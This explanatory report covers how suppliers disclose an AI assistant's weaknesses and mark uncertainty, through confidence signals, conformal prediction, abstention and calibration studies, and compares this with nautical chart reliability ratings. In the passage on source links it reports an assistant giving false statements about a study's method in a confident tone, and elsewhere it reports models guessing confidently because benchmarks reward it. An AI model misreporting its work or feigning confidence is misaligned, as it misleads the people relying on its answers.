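An accountant can't tell whether a French client's pension counts as a "complex international matter". "Less accurate" could mean 96% instead of 98%, or 60%. Almost everything she sends to a client is important, so the second sentence amounts to telling her to check everything. With the results from the supplier's own test, the statement could read:

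> In September 2026, version 3.2 answered 12 of 20 questions about foreign pensions correctly. Outside accountants wrote and marked the questions. The true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. An accountant needs to redo the calculation from the original documents before an answer about a foreign pension is sent to a client.

The new version is about four times as long, so a supplier can't write one for every possible weakness. The supplier should start with the tasks where errors are most frequent or do the most harm, and name a check that could catch the error, such as having the work "redone from the original documents." "Verify" would be poor advice if the accountant could only do so by asking the assistant again, since it may repeat its mistake.

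A statement can pass all five checks and still mislead. The supplier might have chosen easy questions or tested several versions and reported the best one. A firm buying the assistant can ask to see a few of the questions, or try the assistant on some of the firm's own finished cases. If the assistant gets far fewer right than the firm would expect from the document, the firm should doubt the document's other figures too.

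### Why suppliers hold back

A supplier that publishes "12 of 20" may lose a sale to a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's product is worse. In 1981 the economists Grossman and Milgrom separately showed how the market might solve this by itself. Suppose three suppliers sell assistants that get 95%, 80% and 60% of answers right, and buyers know only that the average is about 78%. The best supplier gains by publishing its result. Buyers then know that the other two average 70%, so the one with 80% gains by publishing too. Only the worst supplier stays silent, and buyers can infer that its result is the lowest.

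This works only if buyers treat silence as a bad sign and can believe and compare the figures. But a buyer who finds no warning may assume there is no problem, and each supplier can choose its own test, so 90% on easy questions looks better than 80% on hard ones. Requiring every supplier to answer the same disclosure questions helps with both problems. The 31 items on the hospital label helped with the first, because a blank would have stood out, but they did not make suppliers use the same test.

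There is a little evidence that openness can benefit suppliers. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with more downloads. But downloads on Hugging Face are usually free, and the new cards weren't mainly lists of weaknesses, so a supplier worried about sales could reasonably want better evidence.

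Disclosing a weakness can also increase or reduce a supplier's legal risk. If a client loses money on a pension, the document shows that the supplier knew about the weakness. But a clear warning is part of the supplier's defense, and a supplier that knew and gave no warning may be in a worse position if its test results come out in court. The most worrying response would be to avoid testing so that there is nothing to disclose. A rule that covered only known limits would reward this, which is a good reason for the EU's requirement that suppliers also disclose foreseeable limits and tested accuracy figures.

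Trade secrets are a more limited obstacle. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical software as nearly impossible to satisfy, partly because makers couldn't tell how to explain their software without revealing proprietary information. The post describes the 2026 version as clearer. This difficulty mainly affects explanations of how a system reaches its answers. A competitor who reads that the tax assistant got 12 of 20 pension questions right learns very little about how it works.

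General warnings take the supplier little effort and can leave users with the work of finding errors. The assistant gets ten of the 100 questions from the accounting firm's staff wrong, and someone warned to check everything must check all 100 answers to find those ten. If the supplier has warned her about foreign pensions specifically, she can find eight of them by checking the 20 answers on that subject. With the general warning, the supplier can blame her for any error she misses, although it knew where most of them were and she did not.

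Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate them. This is true for tests that need access to the model or large sets of cases, but a developer can't know how a particular hospital uses its tool, so some of the checking has to happen there. Stating specific limits helps divide the work fairly, because each side can see what the other has agreed to do.

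A buyer can also write disclosure into its contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase agreements, ask for them again with every model update, and keep their own record of the outputs that staff overturn. It gives an example from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. That rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, so the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%.

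That isn't necessarily an error rate, since a cautious system might pass every doubtful request to a person. But the affected hospitals and patients would still want to know it, especially because the vendors' pay depends partly on savings from denials. The accounting firm could keep a similar record by logging each answer that its staff correct and the type of question. After a few months, it would have its own figure for foreign pensions to compare with the supplier's.

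## Marking uncertainty on individual answers

A junior accountant reading an AI system's answer about pensions needs a signal about that particular answer to judge whether it is right. The supplier can produce this signal in several ways.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but this makes long answers score low just for being long. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual correction, which is to take the root

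p(y | x)^(1/T)

where x is the question, y is the answer and T is the number of tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the product is 0.43 and the corrected figure is 0.76.

An answer's token probabilities take almost no computation to obtain, but they measure how predictable the wording was. An assistant that is equally likely to write "$4,200" and "4,200 dollars" gives each only half the probability, even if it never writes any other amount. A popular misconception can get a very high probability. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied AI systems that had to pick puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. The token probabilities for the choices averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right.

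A supplier can instead ask the model to state its confidence, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. This works even if the developer keeps the token probabilities private. In the puzzle experiment, asking for a probability for each candidate piece gave much better calibrated figures. But a model generates a stated confidence the same way as any other text, and the phrasing of the request can change it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chatbots are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

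A third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten attempts give the same pension figure, the assistant displays 90%. Software must first group the answers by meaning, so that "$4,200" and "4,200 dollars" count as agreement. Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one. The method also doesn't reveal errors that the model makes every time, which were common in *Humanity's First Exam*.

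### Calibrated but useless

A label that is the same on every answer can be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. The table shows how one such label and two other signals, all invented, score on three standard measures. All three signals are applied to the same 100 answers, 80 of which are right.

| Signal | Confidence shown | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
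| Constant | 80% on all 100 answers (80 right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Sorting | 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Inflated | 99% on the same 80 answers, 90% on the same 20 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Testers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap in each group and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For the inflated signal, the gaps are 4 points on 80 answers and 70 points on 20, which average 17 points, or 0.17. *AUROC* measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, and a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1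 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the accountant has time to check 20 of the 100 answers. With the constant signal, she has to pick them at random and will find about four of the 20 errors. With the sorting signal, she can check the answers marked 20% and find 16. The inflated signal would help her just as much if she checked the answers with the lower number, even though its Brier score is slightly worse than the constant signal's.

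The supplier can correct the inflated signal by checking a few hundred answers and changing the labels to match the results, so that "99%" becomes 95% and "90%" becomes 20%. It can't correct the constant signal this way, because right and wrong answers have the same label. For a supplier that can relabel, poor discrimination is therefore a more serious fault than poor calibration, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment because it ignores the actual numbers. The new labels depend on the mix of questions, so the supplier has to repeat the check if staff start asking about different things.

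### Returning a set of answers

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the supplier chooses. Suppose the tax assistant must classify a foreign pension payment as fully taxable, partly taxable, exempt or taxable only abroad, and the supplier wants the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

The supplier first collects 99 questions with known answers, which must not have been used in training. For each one, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the right answer, so a high score means the assistant did badly. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n examples and an error target of α, the cut-off is the score at position

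⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. For each new question, the assistant returns every classification with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the accountant sees "fully taxable or partly taxable". If the first is 0.96, she sees only "fully taxable". A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

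This works because the new question is drawn from the same source as the other 99. If all 100 scores were sorted, the new one would be equally likely to land in any position. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The assistant's probabilities do not need to be well calibrated. If they are poor, the sets are larger but still contain the right answer 90% of the time.

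The guarantee is an average over cases like the calibration examples, so it may not hold for a particular kind of task. The sets could contain the right answer for 78 of 80 questions on domestic tax but only 12 of 20 on foreign pensions, and the overall rate would still be 90%. An accountant who reads "90%" beside a pension answer would be badly misled. The supplier can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for pensions. For a 10% error target, it would use the 19th smallest score from 20 pension examples, and it would need at least nine examples to set a cut-off.

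The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions. With any particular set of 99 questions, the true rate could easily be 87% or 93%. And if tax law changes after the supplier has set the cut-off, new questions are no longer like the old ones and the guarantee no longer holds.

A letter to a client has no short list of possible versions, so offering a set of answers is less practical. The supplier can use a confidence score to decide whether the assistant should answer.

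### Declining to answer

The simplest form of abstention is to withhold any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. The threshold should depend on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is the rule Vafa and colleagues used for their cautious users. The threshold is 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9.

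With the sorting signal from the table, a 75% threshold would let through 80 answers, 76 of them right. Accuracy would rise from 80% to 95%, but four right answers would be withheld. With the constant signal, the same threshold would let every answer through, and an 85% threshold would block them all.

Some questions have no right answer as asked. "How much can my client deduct?" can't be answered without the tax year and the expense. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that a single threshold on an answer's uncertainty can't identify both likely errors and questions that the system should not attempt. An assistant might be confident about a deduction because it has assumed the wrong year. It needs a separate check of whether the question can be answered, and often the best response is to ask for the missing fact.

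Current models seldom mark uncertainty on individual answers. In the puzzle experiment, the error rate was 0% with very detailed instructions and 77% with vague ones, but GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Stated uncertainty can also reflect one source of error but not another. It rose when instructions were vague but hardly changed when pieces looked similar, even though similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%.

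### How good current signals are

Developers publish little about how well their models are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports the same for a longer list and identifies the GPT-4 report as the last major one with calibration curves. Neither list includes GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models. The omission matters partly because the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot can damage calibration. The GPT-4 report documented this for training on human feedback, and *Position* (2026) cites later evidence for other kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

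Independent tests of stated confidence give very different results for different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models answer 41 questions three times each, using a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 on all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. These ratings are close to the constant signal in the table, and they are also too high.

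Claude Fable 5 did better. It stated a confidence of at least 90 on 97 answers, with an average of 94.5, and 95% of them were right. Of its 26 less confident answers, 69% were right, so an accountant could have used the stated confidence to decide which answers to check. The test is small, and its marking software marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so both models' true accuracy was probably higher. In a harder version with irrelevant documents mixed in, 72% of the six models' wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more. Provisional re-marking reduced that to about half.

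Claude models were also well calibrated when labeling texts for social science research. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports typical calibration errors of 0.066 for Opus 5 and 0.073 for Fable 5.1. Sixteen of the 19 language models in the comparison had errors above 0.157.

On harder problems, stated confidence can be far too high and still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The researchers removed unsuitable entries, leaving 87 problems. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every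 time.

Its AUROC, however, was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly have started with the 17, as long as she didn't expect to solve most of them. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, several of which used the same method. The model had also chosen the problems, which probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because problems that look solvable to it will include many whose difficulty it underestimated.

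Most users never see a number and have to judge from the wording. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. For each step of the working, another model rated how decisive the language was, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared this with an estimate of internal confidence:

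F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is decisiveness and C is internal confidence. They estimated C in three ways, from token probabilities, from the model's internal activity and from agreement among ten resampled continuations.

The match was only moderate, and decisiveness was a poor guide to accuracy. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.67 for decisiveness on legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time, and 0.68 on a set of very hard expert questions, where it was right only 6% of the time. Prompts that had made ordinary chatbots' wording more faithful made almost no difference to the reasoning models.

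Training a model to reason could also make it sound more hesitant without making it less confident internally. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness in one pair of Qwen models fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after such training, while confidence estimated from internal activity stayed above 0.9. Phrases like "wait, let me check that" in a model's reasoning may therefore reflect a habit of style rather than doubt.

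The three estimates of internal confidence often disagreed about the same text. Across whole answers, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the token probabilities but only 0.10 with agreement among samples. It is unclear which estimate should count as "confidence", so a claim that a model expresses its confidence faithfully means little without the method used to estimate it. Gani and colleagues tested only models with public weights, most of them small, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 may behave differently.

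### Why models guess

One explanation for why language models rarely say "I don't know" is that most benchmarks give no credit for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Most benchmarks are scored the same way, so a developer who selects models by their benchmark scores will favor the ones that guess. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

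A model starts guessing at birthdays before any such test, in the first stage of training. It learns to predict text at this stage, and a fact that appears only once is hard to distinguish from a plausible invention. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but benchmarks give developers little reason to do so.

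In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the argument with 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. As a safeguard, they had the model answer each question twice and abstain if it judged that the two answers disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably prefer the safer version, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank it lower.

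The proposed remedy is to state the marking scheme in the question, for example by telling the model that declining earns 75% of a point. Under these *open rubrics*, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty. This included a penalty of zero, where the models were told to guess and used the second answer to pick the better one. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models without the safeguard got negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. An accounting firm therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" until someone has tested whether the assistant follows it.

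Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how serious an error would be, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may still guess in ordinary use. Some tests, including AA-Omniscience, which covers factual knowledge in a range of fields, penalize guessing without telling the model the penalty. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score, 54 to Fable's 46.

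Another test, AbstentionBench, mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, so a model can't do well by declining everything. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), the unanswerable ones include questions that lack needed information, rest on false premises, or have answers that are unknown or have changed since training. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that AbstentionBench showed that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. Most leading models now have such training.

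Some developers have started to directly reward models for saying "I don't know." *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward sets the balance between errors and refusals, so a developer has to decide how cautious the model should be for all users.

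*K2-Horizon* (2026) trains a family of open models with "I don't know" as the correct response to some questions, mainly those whose answers depend on an unnamed source or date, such as the calories in a product or a current regulation. It keeps only sample responses that are fully correct or that abstain. This should help a tax assistant notice when a question lacks a year. It is less clear how much it helps when a question about a French pension is complete and clear but the assistant gets it wrong.

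### What each display claims

Once the supplier has a confidence signal, it has to decide what the accountant will see. The same low confidence in a pension answer could appear in any of these forms.

| Display | Example | What it claims | How a reader could misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "60% likely to be right" | Of all answers with this label, 60% are right | As meaning that 60% of the content is right, or as a rate for pensions when it is an average over all subjects |
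| Word | "Probably" | The answer is more likely right than wrong | As a much higher or lower chance than the supplier meant |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but…" | Confidence in this answer is low | As the result of a check, when it may be a habit of phrasing |
| Highlighted words | A shaded dollar amount | The shaded words are less certain than the rest | As a sign that the unshaded words are correct |
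| Source links | A link to a tax authority's page | The answer is based on that page | As proof that the page supports the answer |
| Refusal | "I can't answer this reliably" | The chance of being right is too low | As meaning that no answer exists, or that every answer the assistant does give is safe |

A number is the only one of these markings that a tester can check for calibration without first deciding what it means. The tester still has to define "right", which is easy for a tax figure and hard for a three-page letter that may contain one bad paragraph. A supplier that prefers words can define them in the standing document, for example by stating that answers marked "probably" were right 60% to 80% of the time in testing.

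Highlighting can show where the problem in a letter is, but its usefulness depends on how the system chooses what to highlight. Shading based on token probabilities could mark an unusual surname or an arbitrary choice between "large" and "substantial", yet miss a wrong figure to which the model gave a high probability. Generating the letter several times and shading the facts that differ between versions would be more useful, though it would still miss errors that appear in every version.

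Source links give the accountant a way to look for errors, whereas the other displays estimate the chance of one. Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which is only the model's assertion that a source supports what it says, from a "receipt", which someone else can verify against a fixed document. A link to the exact paragraph of a tax treaty comes close to a receipt, but a link to the tax authority's home page leaves the accountant to do the research again. Even a good link lets her check only the statement it is attached to. When Fable 5 helped Sánchez write the paper, it gave accurate tables of results alongside false statements about how the study worked, all in the same confident tone.

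When an AI assistant declines to answer an accountant's tax question, it should give the reason, because her next step depends on it. She can add a tax year if the question lacks one, but she should do the calculation herself if the assistant is often wrong about foreign pensions. A set of answers marked "90%", such as "exempt or partly taxable", also needs an explanation, since she could take the figure as the chance that each option is right.

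None of these displays is adequate for kinds of questions on which nobody has tested the assistant, such as those about partnership income. The assistant may display 95% for such a question, but the supplier has no test results to support that figure, so the screen should show "untested" instead.

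## Whether navigators, forecast users and pilots heed uncertainty displays

Ships' officers have had a standard reliability rating on their charts since the 1990s, but in a 2011 international survey, most officers who used electronic charts said they ignored it. In experiments with weather forecasts, bus arrivals and aircraft icing, people who saw the uncertainty made better decisions. The differences between those displays and the chart rating suggest what a reliability label needs if people are to act on it.

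### The rating on the chart

A nautical chart usually combines surveys of different ages. The depths in a harbor entrance may come from last year's sonar, and those in the next bay from a weighted line that a naval crew lowered in 1890, but a "12" looks the same in both. The national hydrographic offices that make the charts therefore give each area a *Category of Zone of Confidence*, or CATZOC. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets chart standards worldwide, defines six categories. The table simplifies the version in IHO's *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012) and applies its depth formula to a charted depth of 10 meters.

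| Rating | Positions are within | A charted 10 m is within | Search of the sea floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.6 m | Full; significant features found and measured |
| A2 | 20 m | 1.2 m | Full; significant features found and measured |
| B | 50 m | 1.2 m | Partial; uncharted dangers not expected but possible |
| C | 500 m | 2.5 m | Partial; depth anomalies expected |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Partial; large depth anomalies expected |
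| U | Unassessed | Unassessed | Unassessed |

Suppose a ship needs 6.8 meters of water, including a safety margin, and the chart shows 9 meters. In an A1 area the true depth should be at least 8.4 meters, so the ship can pass. In a C area the true depth could be 6.55 meters, and it could touch bottom. In the C area, a rock could also be 500 meters from its charted position, compared with about 5 meters in the A1 area.

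The rating combines positional accuracy with completeness, which map-makers' quality reports list separately. An area has to meet every condition for a category, so one with excellent positions but only a partial search of the seabed gets a B. An officer who sees the B can't tell whether charted rocks may be in the wrong place or some rocks may not have been found.

### What mariners said about it

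In 2011 the IHO asked its member states to pass a questionnaire on to mariners. It received more than 600 responses and analyzed 574 of them. About three-quarters of the respondents had more than ten years of navigation experience.

| Quality display | Respondents who answered | Said they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Source diagram on a paper chart, showing who surveyed each area and when | 405 | 296 (73%) |
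| Zone diagram on a paper chart, showing the confidence ratings | 109 | 82 (75%) |
| Confidence ratings on an electronic chart | 193 | 44 (23%) |

The other 149 users of electronic charts (77%) did not use the ratings. Since the zone diagram on paper charts contains much the same information, the IHO concluded that mariners disliked the electronic display, not the ratings themselves.

The comparison favors paper, however, because IHO asked only people who said their charts had a zone diagram whether they used it, which leaves out anyone who had never noticed it. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. About 250 more respondents would need to have had a diagram and overlooked it to bring the paper figure down to 23%.

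IHO also asked the people who ignored the paper diagrams why they did so. The reason they chose most often from its list was that they had traveled the same route many times before. That can be a good reason, because a ship that has crossed a stretch of water 50 times at the same draft has in effect tested it, though only along that track. The most common reason people wrote in themselves was "I trust that the charts are correct." People who already trust the charts see no reason to check the diagrams, which are meant to show where that trust is misplaced.

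All these figures are self-reported, and the same survey shows that such answers can be very inaccurate. Of those asked about the dotted line that marks a danger, 76% said they understood it, but only 44% of that group could explain it correctly, or about a third of everyone asked. Only 44% said they knew why some depths are in upright numerals, which mark less reliable soundings, and 36% of that group were right. Many thought the numerals were in different units.

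The marking was strict. For example, IHO counted an explanation of "Rep'd (1999)" as wrong unless it mentioned that nobody had confirmed the reported danger. IHO acknowledged that another marker might have produced different figures. Harper (2011), in *Summary of Results from the DQWG Questionnaire to Mariners*, asked whether an officer would treat such a depth differently from an ordinary one. If she would steer around both, her incomplete definition does no harm, and the note may not be worth its space on the chart.

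Of the respondents, 66% felt they had received too little training on data quality, and 78% wanted more. Those percentages come from about 277 of the 574 participants, and people who care about the subject may have been more likely to reach that part of the questionnaire.

Infomarine's *ECDIS knowledge gaps exposed* describes a more recent report on 5,000 assessments of bridge teams, in which many respondents misunderstood CATZOC and other indicators of survey reliability. (ECDIS is the type of electronic chart display that large ships must carry.) According to Marine Link, the assessments came from a free online tool run by NorthStandard, a marine insurer. The tool's users are not a random sample of officers, but the result suggests that the problem IHO found in 2011 persists.

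### What was wrong with the rating

Electronic charts show the ratings as clusters of stars, with more stars for better data. A1 water gets six and D water gets two. The symbols are therefore thickest over the best-surveyed water, where officers have the least need for a warning and may most need to read the depths underneath. Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data* reports that mariners disliked the stars, did not understand them and could not make adequate decisions with them.

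The ratings were also inconsistent. The IHO cites an earlier study by Harper, which found that national offices varied significantly in how they rated old surveys. A ship crossing an ocean could therefore pass through two areas with the same rating but very different data. The IHO has since published *Guidelines and Recommendations for HOs for the Allocations of CATZOC/QOBD Values* (2025), which includes a summary of how 12 member states assign the ratings.

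Offices are also leaving less water unassessed. Ranka (2025), in *CATZOC vs ENC Usage Bands*, compared one large chart database in November 2021 and March 2025 and found fewer U (unassessed) ratings on charts of every scale. This is progress in disclosure, but not necessarily in surveying, because an office can replace a U with a D without a new survey. A D rating covers both poor data and data that the office can't assess for lack of information.

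Another fault was that a rating did not change as the data aged. The Goodwin Sands, off Kent, England, moved 1,500 meters in the 12 years between two surveys, leaving sandbanks that dry out at low tide where the water had been 20 meters deep. After a high-quality survey in September 2009, the area got an A1 rating, which implies that charted positions in shallow water are accurate to within about 5 meters. Hydro International puts the average movement at 2.4 meters a week, so the chart could be outside that limit in just over two weeks.

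The survey was as good as the rating implied, but the chart soon stopped matching the sea floor. IHO's *New ways of representing quality of bathymetric data for surface navigation* argues that a high-quality chart accurately shows how good its data are under current conditions, whether the data are new or old. An excellent test of an AI system would have the same problem as the survey if the supplier had since replaced the version tested.

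### The grounding of the *Nova Cura*

On the morning of April 20, 2016, the Dutch freighter *Nova Cura* ran onto a reef at normal speed in the strait north of the Greek island of Lesbos. Its electronic chart showed 112 meters of water, but the crew could see the rocks from the bridge. The ship was a total loss.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Digital navigation* (2017) explains how this happened. The second mate had planned a voyage to Izmir by a route west of Lesbos. When the destination changed to Aliaga, the captain chose the northern route because it was two hours shorter and would let the ship load a container the same day. He set new waypoints but did not repeat the rest of the planning.

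On the morning of the accident, the first mate thought a waypoint was too close to the reef, so he and the captain moved it from 415 meters away to between 500 and 600 meters. But the chart showed the reef about 400 meters north of where the ship struck it. The Greek navy's hydrographic office, which had surveyed the strait in 1967 and made the electronic chart from its old paper one in 2004, had rated the area U.

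That rating was in the chart data throughout the voyage, but the display hid it by default, so an officer had to find it in a menu. The captain had 26 years at sea and the officers had taken a standard course on electronic charts, yet the captain and second mate did not know the rating for the strait. The Board found the crew were unfamiliar with CATZOC ratings altogether.

Seeing the U might not have prevented the accident. The letter doesn't specify a distance, so the captain could not have learned from it how far away to stay. If he had treated the area as a C, he would have kept more than 500 meters from the charted reef, which might still not have been enough. Checking a second source would have been more useful. The written sailing directions described the danger, and a British paper chart, which drew on satellite images, showed shallow water where the ship struck. Two lighthouses on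 Lesbos also marked the danger with colored sectors, but the captain, who had seen the lights, thought one of them referred to a different shoal.

The Board concluded that adequate planning would have kept the ship off the reef even with the wrong chart. It also criticized hydrographic offices for putting old surveys into a modern system, which can make users think the data are new. The chart display could mark the ship's position to within a few meters, which made the distance to the reef look equally precise. One accident with several causes can't show how often a hidden rating leads to a grounding, but it shows that a responsible office can disclose a weakness and still not reach the person the disclosure was meant to protect.

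In *Subjective and Objective Evaluation of Data Quality Visualization Methods on Navigational Charts*, Kastrisios and Ware (2022) give three examples of what can happen when crews don't account for the quality of chart data. They cite the *Nova Cura* and official investigations into the groundings of the *Stellar Banner* and of the tanker *Pazifik* off Indonesia in 2018.

### Redesigning the rating

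After the 2011 survey, IHO's working group on data quality decided to drop CATZOC from S-101, the planned new standard for electronic charts. Under the group's plan, as Hydro International describes it, each chart would hold the accuracy of positions and depths, the extent of the search and the likelihood of change as separate items. The display would combine these, perhaps with the tide and the ship's draft, into one indicator that an officer could open to see the parts. The officer might want the details when planning a route but only the indicator, or nothing, while steering.

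This was hard to carry out. Some chart producers doubted that software could reliably convert the old ratings into the new items, and ships would have to use old and new charts side by side for years. IHO's *Alternative for Modelling of Quality of Bathymetric Data* (2021) therefore proposed putting CATZOC back for the transition and basing the display on it. The working group and the drafters of the standard also disagreed about the item for changes in the sea floor. The working group wanted to remove it because nobody can judge change in a place with only one survey, while the drafters thought removing it might be a step backward and proposed making it optional.

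CATZOC's successor, *Quality of Bathymetric Data*, keeps much of the old scale. According to *Innovative Approaches to Support Precision Navigation*, from JHC/CCOM, an ocean-mapping center at the University of New Hampshire, categories A1 to D become 1 to 5, with the same limits for accuracy and coverage. A new category, O, covers ocean deeper than 200 meters, where a ship can't touch bottom.

Charts will stop using the stars, and Kastrisios and Ware designed two possible replacements. They wanted symbols that interfere little with the chart, clearly match the categories, emphasize poor data, are easy to remember and work on both day and night screens. Each design fills an area with a see-through pattern of small groups of lines or dots. The number of lines or dots in each group shows the area's category, so an area rated 4 has groups of four. Unlike the stars, these patterns get denser as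 the data get worse.

They tested both designs against three color schemes, first in an online survey of professionals and then in a laboratory, using artificial charts. Respondents ranked the lines first, the dots second and solid colors third. In the laboratory, people read the dots fastest and with the fewest errors, while transparent color was slowest and had very high error rates. Color schemes did much worse in the survey's one test question, where not every category was on the screen. A reader can still count three dots without seeing the other categories, but has nothing to compare a single shade of orange with.

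People's preferences only partly matched what worked. The professionals preferred lines, although the dots did better in the laboratory. In the 2011 survey, mariners had asked for a color overlay they could turn on when they wanted it. A supplier that picks an uncertainty display by asking users which one they like could end up with one that works less well.

These tests measured whether people could identify a category, which is easier than deciding whether to sail through an area in that category. To decide, an officer still has to subtract the depth error from each sounding, allow for the ship's movement and the tide, and estimate how far each danger might be from its charted position. The New Hampshire researchers have therefore designed two displays that do this work. One draws a band around the planned route, as wide as the position error in each area, and highlights dangerous depths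 inside it. The other draws the band around the dangers.

Current displays can search for dangers within a fixed distance of the route, but no single distance suits every area. A distance of 275 meters would miss some dangers in water rated C, where charted positions can be off by 500 meters, and would produce false alarms in water rated A2, where the limit on position error is 20 meters. IHO (2025) reported that chart committees agreed to consider making the new displays account for these errors, beginning with guidance for chart producers.

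S-101 became operational in January 2026, along with standards for related data such as detailed models of the sea floor, water levels and currents. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, has set a transition period for introducing the new displays that runs until January 1, 2029. However, IHO's *The S-100 framework is now operational* (2026) noted in March that approved displays were not yet on sale. The dot and line patterns were added to an alternative set of symbols in September 2023. According to JHC/CCOM, IHO's project team for S-101 expected a laboratory in Singapore to test them in simulators and at sea.

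Early trials of the new charts are encouraging, though none of the published results isolates the effect of the quality rating. IHO reports that in New Zealand's Tory Channel, scores for understanding the charted surroundings in an emergency were 19% higher with the new sea-floor models than with the old charts, and scores for support in making decisions were 58% higher. These scores came partly from questionnaires.

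In May 2026, the UK's charting agency described simulator trials in which commercial bridge teams planned a passage from Portsmouth to the oil terminal at Fawley, first with old charts and then with new data layers added (UKHO, 2026). UKHO reports that the teams found significantly more safe waypoints with the new layers and thought the display was clearer. Some of the improvement could have come from planning the same passage a second time.

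The training company ECDIS Ltd ran a larger set of trials with 100 seafarers, displays from ten manufacturers and about 1,000 hours of simulated navigation. AM Nautical's *S-100* reports that instructors rated awareness of the ship's surroundings positively in 90% of cases, but participants complained about clutter in nearly every debriefing. The trials did not establish that the new charts reduced navigational errors or planning time. A clearer quality rating will have to fit on the same screen as currents, warnings and water levels.

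### Displays that improved decisions

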